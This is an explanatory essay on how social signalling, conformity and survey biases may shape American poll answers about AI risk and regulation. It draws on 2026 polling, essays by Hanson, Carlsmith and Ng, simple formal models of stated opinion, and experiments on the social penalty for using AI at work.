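# Social signalling in public opinion on AI risk and regulation

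## What the public says about AI, and why the answers need interpreting

Public opinion on artificial intelligence (AI) is what ordinary people, as opposed to developers and officials, think about the technology's risks, pace and regulation. Researchers measure it mostly with surveys, and the American surveys of 2026 largely agree that most people think AI is moving too fast and want the government to regulate it more. Social signalling is saying or doing something partly because of what it tells others, or oneself, about the kind of person one is. Some of the alarm and some of the enthusiasm in the polls could be signalling. A legislator deciding whether to spend effort on an AI law would want to know how much, because a worry that people only profess raises a poll's percentage as much as one they act on.

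### The polls of 2026

Between 24 and 28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about AI. They came from a probability panel, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection, and the margin of error was plus or minus 2.9 percentage points. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% said AI in the United States is developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter were content with the pace. Roughly eight in ten wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control.

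Polling on regulation gives similar numbers. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 October, found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI, up six points from December 2025, and 12% wanted less. Majorities of both parties wanted more, as did 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who love the technology.

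Between 17 February and 20 March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked 1,330 adult citizens how they judged the government's efforts to regulate AI so far. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that 65% chose "too little", 26% "about the right amount" and 8% "too much". When the centre repeated the question in June and July with 1,320 people, nearly all of them the same ones, 68% chose "too little". The full table of results, *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026), gives a 95% confidence interval of −2.1 to +7.2 points for that change, so there may have been no change.

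Pew Research Center (2026) provides a longer series. Since 2021, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share answering "more concerned" was 38% in December 2022, rose to 52% by the following summer, and was 52% again in June 2026. On this measure, most of the rise in concern came in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and the share has barely changed in the three years since, even though models have become much stronger.

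These polls all measure opinions about how risky AI is, how fast it should advance, and who should control it. They don't measure what people do with AI, or what they admit to doing.

### Why an answer is weak evidence of a worry

People can tell a pollster that the government should do more without having to pay for the regulation, wait longer for products, or give up another cause. Navigator Research also asked people to pick the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. In that question, 21% picked AI, three times the share ten months earlier, while 61% picked inflation and the cost of living. The share who rank AI among their top five issues is therefore about a third of the 66% who want more regulation of it. The others may still be sincere, since a person can want something that comes sixth on her list, but many of the 66% clearly have only a mild preference.

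People may also make up an answer on the spot. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews the field for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), using a database of about 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023. It describes one view from political science, that respondents have no stored opinion and instead average whatever considerations are on their minds at that moment. An "I don't know" option lets such people avoid making up an answer, but only 11% of the questions in the database offered one.

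In the summer wave of the Annenberg survey, 47% of people who had not used AI in the past month had heard little or nothing about it. Yet of all these non-users, 71% said the government has done too little to regulate AI, and 2% were unsure. When the centre asked in the spring whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulation, 42% of non-users were unsure. The most likely reason for the large difference is that "not sure" was a visible option in the spring question but not in the summer one.

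Still, Annenberg's panel shows that the answers are not just noise. It surveyed 1,241 people in both waves, about four months apart. If they had made up their answers afresh each time, the correlation between the waves would have been near zero. It was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for local data centres, even though opposition to those data centres rose by 12 points over that time. (Annenberg published no such correlation for the regulation question.) But stability doesn't show whether an answer is sincere, because answers that express party loyalty are stable too.

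The AP-NORC and Annenberg polls use better sampling than most earlier surveys. Dreksler and colleagues found that 18% of the surveys for which they had the information used probability samples, while 43% recruited people online with no quotas or adjustments. Several of the same researchers add in a follow-up, *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025), that small differences in terminology can produce very different responses, so it is risky to infer a trend from two polls by different firms.

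### Four terms

An answer may be given with little at stake or made up on the spot, and it may also serve a purpose other than reporting a belief. The broadest term for this is signalling. People can signal by voicing fears about AI or by dismissing them. An engineer is signalling if he tells colleagues that such fears are overblown partly to avoid looking like someone the technology has left behind. He may also fully believe what he says, since signalling concerns why a person speaks, and true statements can be signals too.

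Sincere concern is worry that a person would feel and act on even if nobody were watching and no group loyalty were at stake. An example is a mother who takes a chatbot off her child's phone and tells nobody.

Social desirability bias is the error that arises when people give survey answers that look good instead of true ones. For example, someone who has never thought about AI safety might tell an interviewer that she is very worried because she thinks a responsible person would be.

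Expressive responding means giving a survey answer to show support for one's side rather than to report a belief. President Trump has resisted slowing AI down, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report for the Associated Press in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A voter who doesn't mind the pace of AI might therefore answer "too fast" to show opposition to him, and one of his supporters might answer "about right" to show support.

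These categories overlap, which limits what can be measured. Expressive responding is a way of signalling loyalty, and a person can be sincerely worried about AI and also glad that others know it. So no fixed share of the 64% is signalling. A better question is how far the 64% would move if respondents had no audience or loyalties.

### Explanations that involve no signalling

Even if a poll answer is not a plain report of worry about AI, the person may not have been signalling. Ignorance, a habit of agreeing, material interest and distrust of companies could each produce the same answer.

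Some of these answers certainly come from ignorance. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2022 Ipsos poll in which 12% of respondents claimed to know at least a fair amount about a politician whom Ipsos had invented. They attribute this to social desirability bias, but carelessness or confusion with a real name would explain it equally well. Whatever the cause, 12% is far too small a share to create a split of 64 to 8. Alarm is not found mainly among the uninformed, either. In Annenberg's summer wave, 63% of the heaviest AI users said "too little", only eight points below the non-users, and nine in ten of these heavy users had heard at least a moderate amount about AI.

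Acquiescence bias is the habit of agreeing with whatever an interviewer proposes. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* summarises 2023 experiments in which Hill and Roberts gave random halves of their sample opposite versions of the same yes-or-no questions. They found that the bias can raise the measured prevalence of some conspiracy beliefs by upwards of 50%. The effect on ordinary policy questions looks smaller. In a British experiment on aid to Ukraine, YouGov found that 22% to 24% agreed that the government was not doing enough, while 17% picked "too little" from a list of "too little", "too much" and "about right". Annenberg used the same kind of list to ask about AI, and AP-NORC used an equivalent one to ask about pace, so acquiescence cannot explain the majorities they found.

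Leading wording distorts answers more. In a second YouGov experiment, on the European Convention on Human Rights, attaching a reason to one side of the question shifted support for that side by 13 to 18 points. In *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, criticises a recent AI poll by Blue Rose Research for leading wording, because respondents had to choose between help for American workers and incentives for companies that eliminate jobs. The criticism of the wording is fair, but it does not apply to the polls above, which attached no reasons to either side.

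Part of the demand for AI rules reflects a general preference for regulation that has little to do with AI. YouGov's *Industry Regulation* (2026), a March poll of 1,116 adult citizens, covered dozens of industries, and more people wanted additional regulation than wanted less for every industry in the published table. Even for grocery shops, the split was 45% to 9%. But demand was well above this general level for AI, which came first with 79% wanting more regulation, ten points ahead of social media. The 79% is also 14 points higher than Annenberg's figure from the same weeks. The two polls differ in both sampling and wording, and the gap between them is a good reason not to rely on any single figure.

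It is easy to find people whose worries about AI reflect material interest. Ortutay and Sanders quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, whose main concern about AI is the loss of jobs, including his own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 41% of employed people were at least somewhat worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. But material interest cannot be the main reason people support regulation. Among people aged 65 and over, 73% were not working, and 73% said the government had done too little. Among those aged 30 to 49, the group most worried about their jobs, 57% said the government had done too little. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues report a related pattern from Britain in May 2023, in which 64% of adults expected AI and robotics to destroy more jobs than they create, and 14% worried about their current job. People seem to be answering mostly about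 the country, but the polls do not establish whether they do so from public spirit or for show.

The same article cites a July 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate the AI industry themselves. The agree/disagree format probably inflated that figure by a few points. A person who wants rules because she distrusts the companies may have no particular view about how dangerous the technology is.

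These explanations differ in what they imply about sincerity. If an answer comes from ignorance or acquiescence, there may be no opinion behind it. But Theusch's fear for his job is sincere, and so is a settled distrust of technology executives. Yet either could lead someone to want AI regulated, so support for regulation doesn't show that people fear what AI itself might do.

### What predicts support for regulation

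Another approach is to look at which attitudes correlate. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed 1,099 responses to the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which ran online in the United States from May to July 2023 with a sample designed to match the census. They measured support for slowing AI development and support for bans, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The slowdown scale averaged responses to three statements about public campaigns and government regulation to slow AI development. The ban scale averaged responses to three statements about banning AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and the development of sentience in AI. Perceived risk was the average response to four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in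 the USA, and future generations.

The table shows the simple correlations alongside the coefficients from the full model, which controls for the other predictors and demographics. A coefficient of 0.49 means that an increase of one standard deviation in the predictor is associated with an increase of 0.49 standard deviations in support.

| Predictor | Slowdown: correlation | Slowdown: coefficient | Ban: correlation | Ban: coefficient |
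|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | −0.05 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.41 | −0.14 | −0.26 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.46 | −0.18 | −0.38 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk is the strongest predictor of support for AI slowdowns and bans. Adding it to a model that already included trust and demographics raised the share of variation explained from 28% to 46% for slowdowns and from 20% to 46% for bans. Distrust of companies also predicts support for slowdowns, but much of its apparent effect disappears once perceived risk is in the model. Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with higher trust in government favour regulation, but the simple correlation is about zero. The positive relation appears only when comparing people with equal trust in companies and AI, and the measure of trust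 in government includes beliefs about whether governments have the power to regulate AI.

The correlation in the top row could arise because people want AI slowed down when they think it is dangerous, but it could also arise because some respondents exaggerate both answers to appear cautious. Let *r* be a person's true perception of risk, *p* her true support for a slowdown, and *s* the amount by which a wish to appear cautious raises both answers. The survey records *r* + *s* and *p* + *s*. Even if *r*, *p* and *s* are unrelated, these answers correlate because both contain *s*. If *r* and *p* also have the same variance, the correlation equals the share of the variance in each answer that comes from *s*.

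Display alone could produce the observed correlation of 0.60 only if it accounted for 60% of the variation in both scales, which is hard to believe. A real link plus a moderate amount of display would easily produce the same correlation. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, *s* would not vary, so the correlation would be undistorted even though every average in the survey would be too high.

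The usual checks do little to detect social signalling. One statement in the slowdown scale is reversed ("I oppose government regulation that slows down AI development"), which makes it possible to estimate acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever they say. Average agreement was 4.90 with supporting such regulation and 3.40 with opposing it. If respondents were consistent, the two averages would sum to 8. They sum to 8.30, so acquiescence adds perhaps 0.15 points to each item, which is a small effect. But a respondent who wants to look cautious will disagree with the reversed statement, just as a sincerely cautious one will, so this check cannot distinguish between them.

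Bullock and colleagues say they could not test causes with these data, and they call for experiments and measures of real-world behaviour. To tell a sincere view from a signalled one, a researcher has to keep the issue the same while changing who is watching respondents or what they stand to lose by answering. Little of the older survey work does anything like this. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database built by a Purdue University laboratory with other universities, in which 88% of the questions were about what people know or believe and 7% were about what they do.

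## How reputation could change what people say about AI

Few experiments on AI opinion vary who is watching the participants, but commentators have used motives to explain each other's views. They write mostly in essays and blog posts, and mostly about experts, writers and programmers rather than poll respondents. Their claims are still worth examining because each describes a way that reputation or group feeling could change what someone says about AI.

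### Claims about the worriers

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people who fear AI are "othering" it, or marking AIs out as a group that deserves suspicion. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that frightened people coordinate against a threat by telling each other that it seems dangerously different. That would be partly signalling, since one reason to say such things is to unite people against the threat.

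Hanson recorded conversations about AI risk with more than a dozen people. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he proposes that people differ mainly in how strongly they side with humans against AIs. Those who side more with humans expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at coordinating a revolt. His evidence is that these views go together, which he would otherwise find puzzling.

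A simpler explanation is that someone who thinks developers have little control over an AI's eventual goals will expect selfishness, deception and revolt all at once, without any prejudice. Hanson himself says that seeing differences can cause othering as well as result from it.

In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Overcoming Bias, April 2023), Hanson argues that most people have always feared change and usually protect themselves by dismissing the distant future as science fiction. In his view, chatbots made that future vivid, so people now want regulation to prevent it, much as they turned against nuclear energy fifty years ago. If he is right, the fear is sincere but has little to do with AI in particular. He bases this on four decades of watching audiences react to futurists and offers no survey. One reader replied that he and his friends generally welcome new technologies but still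 think superhuman AI could end the human race.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the othering charge in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. In his reconstruction, people who worry about AI risk fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, seize power and create a worthless future. The charge holds that AIs are no more likely than future humans to do these things, so the extra fear must be partiality towards one's own kind.

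The argument depends on the claim that AIs would be no more dangerous than future humans, and Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't done enough to support it. Hanson expects developers to build AIs that fit into human jobs, and law and competition to restrain them. But an AI could do a human job without having human values, and laws that protect people may stop working if AIs hold most of the hard power. Some differences also justify fear, such as a neighbour wanting to murder people. And many of the most worried people care about the welfare of AIs and don't object to minds made of silicon, which one wouldn't expect of bigots. Carlsmith grants that human values would keep drifting without AI, and that people should feel uneasy about controlling the values of those who come after them.

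Hanson therefore has to show that the fear is mistaken before he can treat it as needing a psychological explanation. He tries to do so in a passage quoted in Panickssery's 2023 linkpost of the Quillette essay, where he puts the chance that an AI suddenly improves itself and escapes human control at much less than one percent. If that estimate is right, the worriers' confidence needs explaining, but if it is badly wrong, many of them may just be responding to a danger.

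In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a letter in The Batch, computer scientist Andrew Ng says that warnings of extinction attract attention, impress investors (a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a lot) and help large companies push governments to burden their competitors. He says he has seen people start with mild warnings, receive praise, and become more alarmist over time. Once they have taken a public position, he adds, they also feel obliged to stay consistent with it.

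Ng is writing about people who know AI well. A retired teacher doesn't gain investors or an audience by telling a pollster that AI is moving too fast. The incentives he describes could still affect her indirectly, if experts' alarm changes what she thinks a sensible person should say. Ng also admits that any one person's motives are hard to guess and says he prefers to argue about the merits of policies.

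In software, some of the pressure comes from peers. Ronacher (2026), in *Communities of Not*, describes groups that form around refusing something, such as cars, children or language models. When a respected developer tries a language model, members of such a group may feel betrayed and join in attacking the developer, who never belonged to the group. Ronacher, also a developer, wrote the post after a mob turned on rsync, a file-copying program. He admits to having behaved this way himself, and he thinks resistance to AI can be legitimate. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, similarly sees the shaming of AI users as a way for anxious knowledge workers to guard the boundaries of their professions. Both works concern AI use, and someone who would never admit to using a chatbot may have no view on regulation.

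In *Why Smart People Make Weak Arguments*, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that among intellectuals and artists, being anti-AI is "an identity signal" that communicates moral seriousness and solidarity. They say that people who depart from the consensus invite a pile-on, while those who repeat the criticisms more loudly gain status. Their examples are complaints about unreliable answers, energy use and stolen training data, with little about catastrophic risk. They don't measure how common any of this is.

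### Claims about the enthusiasts

The same kind of explanation can also be used against people who are excited about AI. Kumar and colleagues say that the heads of AI companies have probably come to believe their own hype, since they gain enormously if others believe it too. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer argues that the hunger for an AI revolution is emotional and comes from dissatisfaction with ordinary life and a wish to live in the most important time in history. When the political scientist Yascha Mounk wrote that people are refusing to face the coming changes, deBoer called the claim "intellectual virtue signaling" and moral grandstanding.

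In the same essay, deBoer guessed that Mounk was defensive because he had language models do most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that this was untrue. The guess fitted deBoer's picture of Mounk well but was still wrong, so a good fit is poor evidence of a motive.

Ed Zitron, another critic of the industry, describes AI boosters as "symbolically aligned" with the technology, as fans are with a sports team. Carrigan (2025) quotes this in *The ugly pathologisation of 'AI boosters'* and worries that the label will spread to anyone who willingly uses a language model. Zitron exempts people who build things with the models every day. If people sometimes express enthusiasm for AI to show which side they are on, polls could understate worry about AI in some groups and overstate it in others.

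### A model of a stated opinion

A small model makes these claims easier to test. Suppose a person's private concern about AI is *t*, on a scale from 0 to 10, and she thinks her group would like her to say *n*. Her actual answer is *s*. She dislikes misreporting her view, and she dislikes disappointing her group. Let the two losses grow with the square of the distance, with weight *k* on truth and weight *w* on approval:

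loss = *k*(*s* − *t*)² + *w*(*s* − *n*)²

The loss is smallest where its derivative, 2*k*(*s* − *t*) + 2*w*(*s* − *n*), equals zero. Solving for *s* gives

*s* = (*kt* + *wn*)/(*k* + *w*)

Her answer is a weighted average of what she thinks and what she believes others want to hear. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012) showed in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?* that an older averaging rule from sociology follows from squared losses of this kind. *Bounds on the Price of Anarchy for a More General Class* (2016) adds an explicit weight on a person's own opinion, which corresponds to *k*.

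| Private concern *t* | Perceived norm *n* | Weight on truth *k* | Weight on approval *w* | Answer *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

A mildly concerned person in an alarmed group might exaggerate and rate their concern as a 6. A very concerned person in a dismissive group, such as an engineer afraid of looking foolish, might understate their concern and give the same rating. A poll would record them as having the same opinion.

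The two people with a private concern of 6 say 7 and 4.5 because their groups hold norms of 8 and 3. If the groups were parties, a pollster would report a partisan gap of 2.5 points even though the two people are equally concerned. The gap grows if people also want to be unlike the other side. *Divergence in Cultural Practices* points out that people abandon tastes when others adopt them, which theories of conformity have trouble explaining. Suppose each person also values distance from the rival group's norm, half as much as she values her own group's approval. The answers become about 8.3 and 3.3, so the gap doubles and the first person's answer is above her own group's norm.

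The model is an illustration. Nobody has estimated *k* and *w* for opinions about AI, and the model squares distances for convenience. *Bounding the inefficiency of compromise in opinion formation* (2017) instead assumes that people minimise the largest distance between what they say and any of the opinions that matter to them. A person with a concern of 4 and a norm of 8 would then say 6, whatever the weights. If losses grew in proportion to distance, she would say 4 or 8, depending on which weight was larger. All three versions put her answer at or between her private view and the norm, but the exact point depends on the version.

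### What conformity does to a poll

Social pressure can change what people say about AI without raising the average concern they express. Suppose five people have private concerns of 3, 4, 7, 8 and 8, and all know the average answer in their group and want to be near it. If approval matters three times as much to them as truth, they say 5.25, 5.5, 6.25, 6.5 and 6.5. The average is still 6, because the people above it come down by as much in total as the people below it go up.

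But a pollster who counts every answer above 5 as "concerned" would find 100% instead of 60%. Conformity can therefore turn a modest majority into a large one without changing average concern, and the same would happen if the majority thought AI was harmless. This matters for a figure like AP-NORC's 64%, which counts the people on one side of a cutoff.

The average does move when people listen to someone who doesn't listen back. Bindel and colleagues analyse a network in which everyone pays attention to one leader. On the 0–10 scale, if the leader's concern is 10 and the followers' is 0, each follower says 5. If the leader starts to listen to one follower, the leader says about 6.7 and every follower says about 3.3. Ng's attention-seeking experts could have this kind of influence, and so could a technology executive who tells a large following that the dangers are nonsense.

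### Three things a researcher can change

Each part of the formula suggests an experiment. The most obvious is to have people answer privately. If *w* then falls to zero, the person who said 6 in an alarmed group says 4, and the frightened engineer who said 6 says 8. Privacy can therefore reveal more worry as well as less, and when a study finds no average change, shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

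Another option is to change the perceived norm. If the person with a concern of 4 learns that her group's norm is 6 rather than 8, her answer falls from 6 to 5. In general, each point of change in *n* moves the answer by *w*/(*k* + *w*) points, so the size of the shift shows how much approval matters relative to truth.

News about what other people think is also evidence about AI. If a respondent learns that many sensible people are only mildly worried, she may reasonably become less worried too, which changes *t*, her private view. In *Understanding conformity*, Bernheim and Exley designed an experiment to test whether conformity works through people's beliefs about each other or changes what they want. If an answer changes with the norm, that suggests social influence, but it doesn't prove that the original answer was insincere.

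A researcher can also increase *k*, the penalty for inaccuracy. Increasing it from 1 to 3 lowered the answer from 6 to 5 in the table, and increasing it to 9 would lower the answer to 4.4. A small bonus for correct answers might increase *k* for a factual question, such as how many jobs AI eliminated last year. But nobody can pay respondents for correctly answering whether the government should regulate AI. For opinions like that, the researcher has to make respondents give up something, such as money or time, for their view.

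All three experiments test for a difference between *s* and *t*. If group loyalty has already changed what a person privately believes, they will show no difference, and in a sense that result will be correct, because she means what she says.

### When the audience is oneself

People want to think well of themselves, and this can influence their answers even in a web questionnaire that no acquaintance will see. Such a questionnaire is close to anonymous, so it should remove most of the pressure from other people, but respondents still judge themselves. Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), quote Adam Smith's idea that people judge their own conduct through the eyes of an imagined "impartial spectator".

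In the model, this splits the weight on approval into two parts. Suppose the person with a concern of 4 puts a weight of 1 on truth, 1 on what others think and 1 on her own self-image, and that both the others and her ideal self would say 8. In public she says (4 + 8 + 8)/3, or about 6.7. In an anonymous survey she says (4 + 8)/2, which is 6. A researcher comparing the two answers would find a distortion of 0.7 points and miss three quarters of the real distortion, which is 2.7 points.

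Bénabou and Tirole cite several studies that suggest this is a real problem. In an anonymous survey of about 1,300 people, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson asked what mattered most in a car. Respondents put environmental performance near the top and social status near the bottom, but reversed the order when asked about their neighbours. Interviews with car dealers gave results in between, which suggests that respondents were flattering themselves as well as being unfair to their neighbours. Kahneman and Knetsch found that the amount people say they would pay for a public good closely follows how much moral satisfaction others expect it to bring.

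Many people think AI regulation, too, would benefit everyone, so saying they support it could bring the same satisfaction. Enthusiasts who like to think of themselves as rational and forward-looking may similarly enjoy answering that the fears are overblown, even if nobody sees their answers.

### Appearing average

The model assumes that people want to say what others say. In *A Theory of Conformity* (Bernheim, 1994), people care instead about what others infer about their character. They act on their own preferences when status matters little, but when it matters enough, many follow one rigid standard even though they privately want different things.

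Orzach (2026), in *Conformity Concerns*, models a version of this. Let *v* be the distance between a person's private view and the group's average view, and *κ* the weight she puts on appearing average. Her audience knows that people shift their answers towards the average and corrects for it. If everyone states a fraction *λ* of their true distance, the audience divides the stated distance by *λ* to recover the true one. Given that correction, stating *λv* is her best choice only if *λ*² − *λ* + *κ* = 0, and Orzach selects the solution *λ* = (1 + √(1 − 4*κ*))/2.

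Suppose the average concern is 6 and hers is 2. With *κ* at 0.16 she says 2.8, with 0.24 she says 3.6, and with 0.25 she says 4. Above 0.25 the equation has no real solution, and she and everyone else say 6. This happens because the audience reads more into small differences as answers get closer together. Moving slightly closer to the average then improves her image a lot and has little downside for her, so everyone keeps moving until they all give the same answer.

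In the weighted-average model, an answer always partly reflects the person's private view. In this model, an answer past the threshold contains no information about the person who gave it. National polls on AI are clearly not past the threshold, since people give different answers, but a workplace or an online forum could be.

The difference also affects whether mistakes about a norm last. Suppose everyone's private concern is 4 but they all think the norm is 8. In the weighted-average model with equal weights, they all say 6. When they notice others saying 6, they say 5, then 4.5, and so on towards 4, so the mistake corrects itself. Orzach finds that if people only want to match each other's actions, they learn the truth however strongly they want to match. But if they want strongly enough to be *seen* as average, they all say the same thing and never learn that they misjudged each other.

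That leads to the unusual prediction that once everyone is giving the same answer, facts about other people's preferences can break the pattern, but facts about the issue can't. Orzach cites a 1998 study by Schroeder and Prentice, in which undergraduates who learned what their classmates thought about drinking later drank roughly 40% less than those who heard only about the health risks. If opinions about AI worked this way, an accurate poll of people's friends would change what they say more than another report on AI's dangers or benefits. Surveys could test whether people misjudge each other's views on AI by asking them what they think and what they believe others think.

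### Appearing good

People who answer questions about AI may want to look responsible or clever rather than average. Bénabou and Tirole theorise that people do good deeds for a mix of three reasons: they care about the cause, they get some material reward, and they want others to see them as public-spirited and not greedy. The third reason matters more when the deed is more visible. In Switzerland, postal voting made it easier to vote but harder for neighbours to see who had voted. Funk found that turnout did not rise overall and fell in small communes.

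Wanting to look good has a different effect on a poll from wanting to look average. Suppose approval rises by *g* for every point of concern a person expresses. She then maximises *gs* − *k*(*s* − *t*)², where *s* is the concern she states, *t* is the concern she privately feels, and *k* is how strongly she dislikes misstating it. This gives *s* = *t* + *g*/(2*k*). With *g* = 2 and *k* = 1, everyone overstates their concern by one point, whatever they privately think, so the average is one point too high. If listeners know this is happening, they subtract the point and nobody's image improves, but anyone who stopped exaggerating would look less caring than she is. In a group that admires boldness about technology, *g* is negative, and with *g* = −2 everyone would understate their concern by one point.

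Bénabou and Tirole also explain why a reward makes a good deed weaker evidence of good motives. If a blood donor gets paid, observers can't tell whether she is generous or short of money. The same applies to the incentives Ng lists. If warnings about AI bring funding and attention, a warning is weaker evidence that the speaker is worried, even when she is sincere. An executive's optimism is also weaker evidence of what he thinks, because he would profit from expressing it whether or not he believed it.

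### Hiding a view and enforcing it

The economist Timur Kuran calls it preference falsification when people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he argues that such pressure can keep an unpopular system in place for years, because people see only each other's public support. In the model, this corresponds to a norm *n* made up of other people's answers, which are themselves distorted.

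Kuran uses thresholds to explain why a system in which people hide their views can collapse suddenly. Suppose ten colleagues all privately worry about AI. The first will say so regardless, the second will say so after one other person has, the third after two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the second colleague waits for two people instead of one, only the first speaks and the office seems unconcerned, even though all ten are as worried as before.

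This may also help explain the jump in concern in Pew's surveys after ChatGPT's release. Some people may have already been worried and felt free to say so once others did. But people had also just seen what chatbots could do, which is a good reason to change one's mind, and the surveys can't separate the two explanations.

People sometimes enforce norms that they privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009), in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, found this in laboratory experiments involving a wine tasting and an academic text. They argue that people who have conformed under pressure want to look as if they did so from conviction, and that criticising a dissenter is a good way to do that. So the pile-ons that Ronacher describes may include people who have no strong objection to language models, or who use them at home.

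### Is there anything wrong with signalling?

deBoer meant it as a criticism when he accused Mounk of virtue signalling and grandstanding, but philosophers disagree about whether such behaviour is bad. Justin Tosi and Brandon Warmke, in *Moral Grandstanding* (2016), define grandstanding as contributing to public moral discussion largely to convince others that one is morally respectable. They think it makes discussion worse. Grandstanders try to outdo each other, so they make more extreme claims and express more outrage than the matter deserves. Listeners eventually become cynical about all moral talk. The experts Ng describes, who start with mild warnings and become more alarmist, would be an example of this escalation if his description is correct.

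Neil Levy argues in *Virtue Signalling Is Virtuous* (2021) that showing commitment to a norm is a central and proper function of moral talk. It helps other people know whom they can rely on. It also gives them evidence, because when many people confidently hold a moral view, that is some reason to take it seriously. People who signal aren't necessarily hypocrites, since they may believe what they say.

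Tosi and Warmke don't deny that a grandstander can believe what she says, or that it can be true. The disagreement is over how much listeners can still learn when people care about how they look, and Orzach's model suggests that this depends on how much they care. Below the threshold, people shade their answers, but those with more private concern still express more, so their answers still provide the evidence Levy describes, though they differ less than people's private views do. Above it, everyone says the same thing, so listeners learn nothing from the agreement, however many people agree.

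Under either position, people's motives are irrelevant to whether AI is dangerous. Kumar and colleagues accuse AI's critics of motivated reasoning, but they point out that this "doesn't refute these arguments" and assess the arguments one by one. Hanson's claim about othering and deBoer's claim that enthusiasts are emotional don't show whether AI is dangerous either. If someone warns that a model could help build a biological weapon, the way to check is to test the model.

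Unlike an argument, a poll answer is testimony. A respondent who says she is very concerned about AI tells a pollster only about herself, and her reasons for saying so affect how much he learns.

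## The social cost of using AI

People adjust the opinions they express to please others only if they expect those others to care. Most research on how people judge each other over AI has been about the workplace, where researchers have asked what observers think of someone who used a chatbot or a coding assistant. These experiments measure reactions to AI use, and there is much less evidence on whether observers also judge people for fearing AI or wanting it regulated.

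### What users expect and what observers think

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants in total. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes each of them. In the first, 497 people imagined doing a work task with either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard tool. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to think them lazier, less competent, less diligent and easier to replace. They were also less willing to say which tool they had used.

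The second experiment suggests that they were right to worry. Another 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who got help from AI, got help from another source, or worked alone. They rated the AI users as lazier and less competent than both other groups, so the penalty isn't just a dislike of people who need help. The researchers wrote 384 versions of the descriptions, varying the employee's age, gender and occupation, and none of these changed the penalty. (The two experiments used different comparisons, so they don't show whether people expect a larger penalty than they would actually face.)

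People lose nothing by rating a fictional employee as lazy, so the third experiment put money at stake. First, 801 people did a visual task and reported how often they used AI. Then 1,718 others played hiring managers and chose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did, knowing that their pay depended on the chosen candidate's performance. Managers who didn't use AI tended to choose non-users, and managers who used it often tended to choose daily users. Since a bad choice cost them money, the managers were probably acting on what they believed about the candidates rather than displaying disapproval.

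The penalty shrank when AI suited the job. In the fourth experiment, 1,006 people judged candidates for manual tasks, such as handwriting notes, or digital ones, such as sending personalised emails. Participants who didn't use AI themselves saw AI users as lazier and therefore as a worse fit, especially for manual tasks. For digital tasks, the penalty disappeared and AI users seemed slightly better suited. The evaluators were all strangers forming a first impression, and Reif told Dolan that the effect may be weaker among people who know each other.

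### Identical code with different labels

In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which 1,026 engineers reviewed the same snippet of Python code, which another engineer had supposedly written either with or without AI. Reviewers who believed that the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9% lower.

*Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that the average competence rating was 6.80 on an 11-point scale in the no-AI group and 6.18 in the AI group, a drop of 0.31 standard deviations (*d* = −0.31). If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 62% of reviewers in the no-AI group gave a rating above the AI group's average. The penalty is therefore modest, and the two groups' ratings overlap a great deal.

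Ratings of the code differed by only 0.12 points, which could easily be chance, so the reviewers marked down the engineer rather than the code. This may be partly justified, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI wrote some of it, just as a blood donation is weaker evidence of generosity if the donor was paid.

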